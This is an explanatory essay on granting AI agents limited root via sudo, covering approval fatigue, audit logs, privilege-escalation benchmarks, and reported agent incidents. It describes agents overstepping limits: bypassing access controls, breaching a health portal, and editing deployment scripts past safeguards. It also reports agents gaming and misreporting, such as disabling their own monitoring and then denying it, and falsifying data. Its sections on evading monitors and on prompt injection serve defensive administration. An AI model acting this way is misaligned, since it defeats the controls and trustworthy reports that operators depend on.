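Many agents can show a person each command and wait for approval. This restores the pause that `NOPASSWD` removes, but it can require many decisions. *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust, which sells privilege-management software, counted about 1.28 million shell commands that coding agents requested in response to roughly 132,000 prompts over four weeks, or 9.7 commands per prompt. At that rate, a developer who gave an agent 30 instructions in a day would have to judge about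 290 commands. Even at ten seconds each, which is little time to assess an unfamiliar command, this would take 48 minutes.

BeyondTrust took the data from early customers and published it alongside a product for controlling agents, so the sample may not be typical. Trent (2026), in *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, points out that the agents requested these commands but may not have run them all. Most shell commands don't need root, so someone who approved only the sudo requests would probably see far fewer requests.

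People who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

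An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding a tired human to the check would have stopped very few more. Anthropic was announcing that this check would replace manual approval by default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but the gap between them and the automated check is still too large to dismiss.

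In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who judged every action individually approved 40% of these seven. They saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. An administrator who sees hundreds of technical commands, nearly all routine, has a much harder job.

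Another group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison between groups is exploratory, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Still, it suggests a risk when an administrator is unsure about a command and grants it subject to approval. The administrator may put off the difficult decision, and the person who later sees the prompt may assume that someone has already made it.

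Experience and knowledge of the risks do not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

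Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not explain what the command would do to their files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

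Tired users often create permanent permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter, which the company considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Administrators have made the same mistake in sudoers files for decades. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

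Approval is more useful when requests are rare and easy to understand. A sandbox, which confines the agent's ordinary commands to a limited part of the system, can remove many of the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced prompts in its coding agent by 84%. The form of the request may also matter, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, so a plan cannot replace the sudoers rule.

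For limited root, it makes sense to let a narrow `NOPASSWD` rule cover the routine command and to ask for a person's approval only for requests such as installing a package. The approval prompt should identify the package and its source. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even when its automated check is on, and a root command on a production server is often such a change.

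### Reading the record

Agents may be easier to audit than people. Sudo can record which command a human administrator ran, but not the conversation or web page that led to it. An agent's software can save the user's instruction, the text the model read, each command it proposed and each result. With this transcript, an investigator could often see whether a strange root command came from the user's request, a misunderstanding by the model or an instruction planted in the text it read.

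Companies can already collect some of this. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes session transcripts available through an interface for compliance monitoring. The interface does not cover local configuration, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) or other companies' models.

The surrounding software has to produce the transcript, because a model's own summary of its work may be wrong. Lindberg's talk *The Agent Has Root* describes how agents in a seven-node fleet failed silently and made false claims. The agent also should not be able to edit the transcript, particularly since some agents have weakened their own monitoring.

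Sudo's log is a useful check on the agent's transcript because a separate program writes it. If the agent has its own account, someone can compare the two and look for root commands that appear in only one. A command in sudo's log with no match in the transcript might have come from a script the agent ran, or from someone else using the account. The comparison is much harder if the agent shares the developer's account.

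Refused requests may be the most useful log entries. A person may cause a refusal by mistyping a command or forgetting which machine they are on, but an agent whose job is to restart one service has little reason to request anything else as root. A refusal could mean that the task needs more privileges than the administrator expected, that the agent is looking for a way around a limit, or that an outsider is steering the agent. The administrator can find out about any of these before the command has done any harm.

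Software can also respond to refusals without waiting for a person. When Anthropic's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, its coding agent goes back to asking the user for approval. An administrator could similarly have software suspend an agent's sudo rules after a few refusals. This would not catch an agent that misuses a permitted command, because sudo would allow it. An agent that often guesses wrong could also set off so many false alarms that people ignore them.

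Few people seem to check what their agents do. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 41 said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

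## What AI agents can do from a restricted account

Researchers test whether an agent can escape a restricted account by letting it run commands from an ordinary account on a Linux machine and telling it to become root. A success shows that a route to root existed and that the agent could use it. The tests don't measure how often an agent doing a normal job would look for such a route, because the agent is told to become root.

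### Twelve planted weaknesses

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, used a benchmark of 12 such tasks, each on its own Debian virtual machine with one planted weakness. Three cases involve sudo or set-user-ID programs: a sudoers rule that allows any command, a rule that allows one root-equivalent program, and a root-equivalent program with the set-user-ID bit on. Three involve careless passwords, such as a root password that is the same as the account's, and three involve secrets left in places like configuration files and command histories. Two involve scheduled jobs that run as root. In the last case, the account has permission to manage containers.

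An agent succeeded if it opened a root session or found the root password within 40 rounds of issuing commands and reading the results. The researchers ran each model three times and counted a case as solved if any run succeeded. This scoring makes the models look more reliable than they were, but it is still a sensible measure for security because an agent that fails can try again and needs to succeed only once.

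The study focused on models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card: Llama3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and WhiteRabbitNeo 7B, which has extra training in security. The researchers also tested the larger Llama3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for comparison. They then made five changes to the software around the models, and tested the models with and without a short hint for each case, such as "there might be some bad sudo binaries". The table gives the number of cases solved out of 12. The first three rows are earlier results on the same benchmark.

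| Tester | No help | Hints only | Changes only | Changes and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human penetration tester | 9 | 11 | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 4 | 8 | – | – |
| Llama3 8B | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Without help, the small models were nearly useless. With both the changes and the hints, two of them matched what GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-turbo achieved with hints alone. The models were the same in every column, so a model's weak result in one agent is little evidence of what it could do in a better one. Because they ran each case only three times, the researchers did not claim statistical significance, and small differences in the table may be due to chance.

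Only Llama3.1 8B refused any of the work. The researchers replaced it with a version with its safety filter removed, so its scores measure only ability.

Probst and colleagues concluded that the models had more trouble finding a weakness than exploiting it. Without hints, no model solved any of the three leaked-secret cases. Sometimes the answer appeared on screen and the model ignored it. In one run, Llama3.1 8B identified the dangerous sudo rule but did not exploit it, because it took the hint about "bad sudo binaries" as a warning not to trust sudo.

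### Why a bad sudo rule is easy to find

A weakness is much easier to find when it is a sudo rule. Sudo lists a user's permissions on request. Public catalogues show which common programs can give a user full root access when run through sudo, so an agent only has to compare the two lists.

In the benchmark, GPT-4o solved both sudo cases without help, one in four rounds and the other in ten. With the changes but no hints, all five other models solved the case in which the rule allowed any command, and three solved the case in which it allowed a single root-equivalent program. With both the changes and hints, all five solved both cases. These models date from about 2024, and some run on a gaming computer. An administrator should therefore assume that any current agent that looks for a well-known mistake in its sudo rules will find it.

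There is less evidence on subtler mistakes. One of the scheduled jobs is a backup that uses a wildcard carelessly. No model solved it in any configuration, and the human tester only came close, even with a hint. The benchmark has no cases about wildcards in sudoers rules, inherited environment variables or flaws in sudo's own code. This is little reassurance, because the researchers expect newer models to score differently, and the manual explains most of those mistakes in plain language.

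Nine of the 12 cases don't involve sudo or set-user-ID programs. An administrator could write a perfect sudoers file and still leave the root password in a text file the agent can read. It is worth searching the machine for readable passwords and keys, and checking which groups the account belongs to, before giving an agent access.

Planted weaknesses are easier to exploit than real ones in some respects. Each test machine had only one, of a well-known kind, and little else to distract the agent. A real server has years of accumulated files and may have no such weakness, though a neglected one may have several. The agents could also try anything without consequences, whereas a real server would log their refused sudo requests.

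Probst and colleagues recommend monitoring for this kind of searching. They also suggest planting decoys, such as fake set-user-ID programs, to waste an attacker's time. Decoys could work even better as alarms on a machine where an agent has a narrow job, because the agent would have no reason to touch them.

### OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits

An administrator can fix every weakness in the benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI looked for weaknesses in the Linux kernel's code, which administrators cannot fix themselves. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the company's system validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges, and generated a patch for each. The system used a model that OpenAI had made for security work and had not yet released. Stegmüller's *GPT-6 Cyber* gives the model's name as GPT-6 Cyber.

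*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes a system that passed work through several groups of agents. Scouts chose parts of the kernel to audit, and analysts searched them for suspicious logic. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents tried to use the confirmed flaws to gain root access with the kernel's modern defences in place. The system also drafted patches, which people reviewed.

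According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and wrote 1,169 working exploits. Some of these relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct exploits. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on, and OpenAI had not weakened them.

The run cost $1.21 million in model use, or $1,279 per exploitable flaw. In July, OpenAI had spent $513,690 on a similar run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 166 flaws, or about $3,100 each. The cost of finding a new way to gain root therefore fell by more than half in three months, even though developers had been repairing the kernel in the meantime. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and paying the people who reviewed its output.

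OpenAI was describing its own product, but other tests had similar results. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote privilege-escalation exploits for Linux without human help. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that asks agents to turn real vulnerabilities into working exploits, includes flaws in the Linux kernel. Claude Mythos Preview produced exploits for 157 of its cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. *ExploitGym* still concludes that exploitation "remains challenging", though both models are older than the one OpenAI used in October.

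Leong wrote that the system had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, but it had only drafted the fixes. According to Radar Digital, after ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 had been discussed publicly. Linux developers did some of this work independently. At least 545 flaws were in none of these groups.

### When the sudo policy is not the boundary

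iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* attributes the conclusion in its title to OpenAI. For anyone who has agents of this quality, or a working exploit from someone else, it is hard to dispute. "Unpatched" also covers more machines than it seems to. When the run ended, an administrator who had installed every available update was still missing fixes for most of the 948 flaws, because nobody had released them.

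Limited root through sudo depends on the kernel to keep ordinary accounts and root apart. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw to become root does so without running sudo, so the sudoers file doesn't restrict it and sudo's log doesn't record it. AppArmor and containers rely on the same kernel, so neither is a dependable second barrier against such a flaw. A seccomp filter can help by blocking system calls that the agent doesn't need, which puts some of the flawed code out of its reach. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so root inside it is not root on the host.

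Sudo rules still matter. The 948 exploits came from a large system of specialised agents, with virtual machines they could crash as often as necessary. An agent installing a package does not have those resources, and a failed kernel exploit can bring down the server it is working on. Exploiting a kernel flaw also takes deliberate effort, whereas a loose sudo rule, such as the wildcard rule for reading logs, can give an agent more access than anyone intended during ordinary work.

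Exploiting a flaw that is already public takes much less effort than finding a new one. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI environment noticed that their machine's kernel had a recently disclosed flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They retrieved an existing exploit, adapted it and obtained root on the underlying machine. A kernel update might have stopped them.

Administrators also have less time to install updates. According to LinuxSecurity, attackers once needed weeks or months to turn a public kernel fix into an exploit, and AI is shortening that time. Kernel updates normally require a restart, so many servers don't get them until a scheduled maintenance period. If an agent has an account on such a server, this delay adds to the risk of giving it limited root, and may matter more than the wording of the sudo rule.

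### Using the same ability to audit

Defenders can run the same searches. Linux Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* describes CVE-2026-64600, a flaw in the XFS file system that could give any ordinary user root and might affect more than 16 million systems. Qualys, the firm that found Baron Samedit, discovered the XFS flaw in a research project using Claude Mythos Preview. An AI tool also found the 2026 flaw in sudo's alert mail.

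OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes a system that uses patterns from old CVEs to search other code for similar flaws, filters out likely false alarms and sends the best evidence to engineers for confirmation. This approach seems particularly suitable for sudo because its history contains several near repetitions, such as the Bash, Perl and Python variables that its developers blocked one at a time. A search for flaws similar to the first might have found the others together.

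It would be better still to run such a search before a release. The 2025 chroot flaw, for example, entered sudo in a single change. Checking one change is much less work than scanning the whole kernel, and developers who catch a flaw before release don't need to issue an advisory or an urgent update. An agent might not have caught this one, though. After a release, review is likely to be the slow part, because someone has to check and distribute each patch, and OpenAI's run produced hundreds of patches at once.

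Auditing a sudo policy should be much easier than auditing a kernel. An administrator can give a model the policy and ask which rules are root-equivalent. The benchmark suggests that even small models will recognise the obvious ones when pointed to them. For the harder cases, the model also needs information about the rest of the machine.

A more thorough test is to copy the server's configuration to a disposable virtual machine, remove any real secrets, give an agent the account the administrator plans to create, and have it try to obtain root, as in the benchmark. If the agent succeeds, the administrator can repeat what it did and correct the rule. If it fails, the rule may still be unsafe, since the models in the benchmark overlooked weaknesses visible in their own output. Several attempts with different models would give more confidence, and it makes sense to repeat the test after major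 updates.

Audit results are sensitive, because a list of a server's weaknesses is just as useful to an attacker. This was one reason Probst and colleagues studied models that run on local hardware. A small local model with good supporting software could check for common mistakes without sending the policy to another company, although it would probably miss more than the best commercial models do.

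## Whether AI agents can be trusted like human administrators

An audit may show that a sudo rule is too wide, but administrators have always lived with some rules like that. How much it matters depends on who holds the permission. The case for being stricter with agents than with staff rests on three premises:

1. Ordinary sudo rules often permit more than their authors meant.
2. Organisations could tolerate this because the people who held the permissions were identifiable staff, with something to lose and little reason to search for gaps.
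3. Agents weaken those restraints.

If all three are true, a rule that is adequate for staff may be inadequate for an agent.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Wildcards, shell escapes and exclusions can all produce such rules, and the sudo manual calls the restrictions in one of its examples "advisory at best". But there is no count of how many real sudoers files contain such rules, so "often" is a judgement based on the manual, bug reports and mailing lists.

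### Staff with something to lose

An operator who may read the system log under the manual's wildcard rule can also use that rule to read the users' hashed passwords. If she does, sudo records her name, and her employer can dismiss her or call the police. She would gain little from it, and she probably doesn't know the rule allows it, because her job doesn't require her to study how sudo compares strings. Josh Bressers's remark that sudo exists for trusted people also assumed that such users are unlikely to abuse their access.

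These restraints sometimes fail. In 2008 the American mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed a contract engineer who worked on its Unix servers, but did not cut off his access until that evening. In the meantime he hid a script designed to wipe the servers the following January. A colleague found the script within days, and a court later sent the engineer to prison. He had much wider access than a limited sudo rule would give. The fact that he could be identified helped to convict him but did not deter him, perhaps because he had already lost his job.

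Stolen accounts are a harder test because an intruder who takes over an employee's account has no job there to lose and good reason to search for gaps, and sudo logs the intruder's commands under the employee's name. Attackers have used both Baron Samedit and the 2025 chroot flaw, so sudo has had users of this kind.

The second premise is therefore too generous as history. Organisations that expected hostile users did not simply tolerate loose rules. Some security standards forbid exclusions, and auditors check policies against the public catalogues of root-equivalent programs. Some luck may also have been involved, since a person who quietly gained root could often erase the evidence. But the history still supports a narrower premise, that a loose rule was tolerable while the account stayed with someone who had good reasons to behave.

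Administrators already apply a stricter standard to accounts that an intruder might reach than to trusted colleagues, and they have to decide which standard should apply to an AI agent.

### What restrains an agent

If an agent has its own account, sudo's log identifies it as reliably as it identifies a person. Identification restrains people because they can lose their livelihood or go to prison, which an agent cannot. Whoever launched the agent can, but may not know what it did. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of three of the four incidents, all from June, until August or September. A small company where nobody reads the sudo log could easily take longer than the model's developer did.

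The main restraint on an agent comes earlier, from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, reports that the company's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. In principle this is better than the threat of dismissal, because a well-trained agent would respect a limit even when nobody was watching. But the training depends on a grader noticing the violation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that OpenAI's agents earned rewards for cheating that the scoring program missed, which would make such cheating more likely.

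Agents also search for alternatives with almost no effort. An employee who wanted a way around a sudo rule would have to spend an afternoon on it and might have to explain the refused requests to a colleague. An agent can try dozens of variations within an hour, and even small models can recognise the better-known mistakes in a policy. It can do this without any interest in the policy itself, because agents solve most problems by trying another command after one fails, which is usually what their users want.

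Agents also differ from human administrators in that many of them can run the same model, and those are likely to share its habits. Perhaps one administrator in a hundred would exploit a loose rule, but if one agent finds a gap by accident on one server, agents on other servers may soon be using it too. Shared habits also make repairs easier, because a developer who corrects a habit can correct it in every copy.

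In some ways, an agent compares well with a human administrator. As far as anyone has shown, it has no debts or grudges, and it does not sell passwords or take them to a new employer. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) argues for treating agents as insiders because they can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. This is a useful way to think about access, but it is less useful for spotting trouble, because employers look for insiders with a motive, and an agent may overstep while trying hard to do what its user asked.

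### Four causes of overreach

An agent can exceed its authority because it misreads an instruction, persists past an obstacle, follows text that an outsider planted, or has an aim of its own. The log entry may be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, clearer instructions help with misreading but not with a hidden aim.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Forlini. The earliest dated from January and most from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more that OpenAI reported on 20 October. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes a breach of the Medicare Statistics Portal that the Australian government revealed separately. The table sorts some of these incidents by most likely cause. The sorting is tentative because it relies on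 short accounts and, for most incidents, on OpenAI's own interpretation of its models' behavior.

| Incident | What the agent did | Most likely cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts, 3 October | Switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team during a repair | Misreading, perhaps with persistence | ABC News |
| Monitoring removed, found 6 October | Removed a program's monitoring while migrating it, then denied having done so | Misreading; the denial is unexplained | ABC News |
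| Government statistics, June | Bypassed a website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | Persistence | Forlini |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | Paid for something with a wallet that the testers had not provided | Persistence | Forlini |
| Medicare portal, June | Accessed non-public files as well as public ones | Probably persistence | Coker |
| Automated grader, 6 October | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation | Unclear | Forlini |

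The two monitoring cases are the most relevant to sudo because both agents were doing routine work with permissions they legitimately held. Someone had told the first agent not to send messages while it searched workplace chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. The second was copying the structure of another project that had no such monitoring. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

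The agent may not have simply misread its instructions. OpenAI thinks this could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The agent's false denial is especially hard to explain as an honest mistake, because an agent that had misread its instructions would have had no obvious reason to hide the result.

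OpenAI says its coding agents generally overstep because they are too eager to finish the task and assume that actions are allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In sudo's terms, such an agent treats its instructions as a denylist. A user who asks for a repair has a small set of acceptable actions in mind and mentions only a few of the unacceptable ones. A colleague can infer the rest from experience of the workplace, but the agent may treat whatever the user left out as permitted. If the sudoers rule is also broader than the administrator intended, neither the instruction nor the rule sets the limit that the user and the administrator both assumed was there.

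One user reported that an agent damaged a server after being asked to reboot it. The report is unconfirmed, but if accurate, it would be another example of this kind. Without the agent's transcript, there is no way to tell whether the agent misread the request or the reboot exposed an existing fault.

Persistence is different because the agent has often noticed the limit. The model that downloaded the hospital data questioned several times in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, but continued. The one that used the cryptocurrency wallet considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the details were public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and the company's analysis of its internal workings indicates that it is aware at the time that these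 actions are transgressive. An administrator therefore can't assume that an agent which understands a rule will follow it.

The Medicare breach probably belongs here too. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task, for which data beyond what the portal offered to the public would obviously have been useful. The breach happened in June but became public only in late September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

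Longer tasks make persistence more of a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that keeps working on a hard problem has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had not caught, and it suspended access while it built new tests. Many system administration tasks, such as finding out why a server is slow, are also long and involve awkward obstacles.

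There is little evidence so far for the fourth cause, an agent pursuing its own aim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming, which means pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, the model had permission checks disabled in ways the company objected to, and its actions in these cases were aimed at completing the user's task.

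A few results are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" in one of six cases OpenAI disclosed in September. That sounds like a bid for independence, but the agent might have deleted the instruction simply because it was in the way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. The models could conceivably have done this because they had a stake in the subject. But carelessness about the consequences is at least as plausible, because Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare.

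An agent with a hidden aim would also try to stay out of such reports. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, and that its written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The published record is therefore stronger evidence that the first two causes exist than that the fourth doesn't.

The first two causes are already a problem for someone writing a sudoers rule. The second premise was that a holder without malice would not use the gaps in a rule, but these agents went past limits with no apparent malice.

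### Planted text and privileged commands

None of the incidents in the table seems to have started with text from an outsider. That is weak evidence about the danger of prompt injection, because many of OpenAI's cases arose while it was training or testing models, when no outsider was trying to steer them. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that this was true of all six September cases.

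Prompt injection changes who can make use of a sudo rule. Before agents, a person needed access to an account on the machine. Suppose an agent maintains a company's build server, is allowed to run a deployment script as root, and reads customers' bug reports. Anyone who can submit a bug report can now try to influence when the script runs and, if the sudo rule doesn't restrict the script's arguments, what it acts on.

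This resembles the case of the stolen account, but the outsider doesn't need to steal one. The outsider has a reason to search for gaps and is hard to identify, so the restraints in the second premise are missing even if the agent itself behaves perfectly. A human administrator who found a request for a root command in a customer's bug report would normally ask a colleague about it.

Developers have made agents much harder to steer. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attempts hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 0.21% success rate is small for a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 19%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one, but an attacker who learns from each failure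 may do better than this estimate.

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested repeated attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. It used 1,810 attacks chosen from earlier competitions. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Because of how they were chosen, these attacks are much better than those on an average web page, but a server worth attacking may attract attackers of that quality.

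The software around the model can also undo some of this progress. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that in six coding agents, this software may give outside text the same authority as an instruction from the user. Training the model better does not fully solve that problem, because the model may be obeying what looks like a legitimate order.

### How often agents overstep

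Lists of incidents don't show how many tasks the agents attempted, and nineteen cases in a thousand tasks would be far more worrying than nineteen in a billion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Its compilers found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in their own tests, and included the 18 cases they thought most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published safety reports, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. Twenty-five of the 44 involved some deception as well as overreach.

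*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions by March 2026. About 1,000 sessions, or at most about one in 10,000, set off a moderate alert, many of them because of deliberate tests. None set off the most severe kind.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it more carefully with Sol. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and had both models produce a new final turn for each, with another model simulating the results of their commands. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

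At Astra's rate, an agent that handled 100 such tasks a day would do something seriously objectionable about every 16 days. This estimate is rough because the tasks came from one company and the monitor can both miss objectionable actions and flag acceptable ones. Whether that rate is tolerable depends largely on what the agent's account can do. Most of these tasks presumably gave the model no root access, and an action that is annoying in a test environment could take down a production server.

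OpenAI describes four of the flagged cases, and an administrator would recognise all of them:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages as that service.
- When a safeguard refused to deploy unreviewed code, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception.
- After an application refused it access, Astra made the changes directly in the database through an administrative connection.
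- Astra set up an hourly helper, gave it more permissions than the job needed, and turned off approval for individual actions.

In the middle two cases, a control blocked a request and the agent found a wider permission that allowed it. A loose sudo rule is that kind of permission. The last case resembles an administrator widening a `NOPASSWD` list for convenience, except that the agent did it for another agent.

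Most tasks never run into a limit, so they give little cause for worry, but an overall rate doesn't show how agents behave when they do run into one. OpenAI tested this separately by starting each trial just after an agent had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden thing in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Astra's 19% is still around 300 times its overall rate of serious flags. The two rates measure different things and aren't strictly comparable, but a refusal from sudo is much more like the barrier in this test than like an average coding task.

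An agent may be more likely to accept a refusal that comes with an explicit explanation than a bare error message. In another test, a second model had reviewed the agent's command, blocked it and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of trials and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect from explicit instructions when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Sudo's refusals are short and do not tell the user to stop looking for another way, so an administrator might reduce the problem a good deal by stating in the agent's instructions that a refusal from sudo is final.

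The best argument for trusting agents is that they can be tested more thoroughly than people. No employer can put a job applicant through 54,218 simulated tasks, or run 500 trials that each begin when sudo refuses a command. Agents are also improving quickly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in a test of destructive actions on production systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%. There are no comparable figures for human administrators, who also take shortcuts, misread requests and delete the wrong files. A current agent quite possibly oversteps less often per task than a tired person does.

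Test results may still overstate how well the models behave. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its improvement does not seem to come from recognising tests, at least not in ways its written reasoning showed. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

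The second premise held for human staff because they rarely looked for gaps and had reasons not to use the ones they found. A low average does not restore it for agents, because an agent may go months without looking and then search thoroughly when a request is refused during a difficult repair. This hardly matters if the rule permits one fixed command and nothing the agent controls can affect it, because there is no gap to find. With a looser rule, the administrator is relying on how the agent behaves at that moment, and should want test results for refused requests on a similar machine before treating it like a trusted colleague.

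## Other ways to give an agent administrative power

An administrator who would rather not depend on an agent behaving well can give it less power to misuse. Suppose an agent maintains a public web server. It has to restart the web service when the site stops responding, read the logs to find out why, and install security updates.

Reading the logs doesn't require root, because the administrator can use ordinary file permissions to let the agent's account read that one log directory. Restarting the service is a single fixed action, but installing updates can replace programs all over the system. In any design, the agent reads text written by strangers, because a web log records parts of what each visitor sent.

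The table compares six designs for this server. The third column refers to the four ways a partial grant can be too broad: a permitted program does too much, a rule matches too much, the caller's settings carry over, or the code that enforces the limit has a flaw.

| Design | What the agent can do | Which failures remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sudo rules | Restart one service and start one update command | The update command does too much; flaws in sudo | Revising rules when commands change |
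| Command filter in the agent's software | Whatever its account can do, except what the filter catches | All four | Little at first, then frequent corrections |
| Privileged helper | Only what the helper offers | A badly chosen operation; flaws in the helper | Writing and maintaining a program that runs as root |
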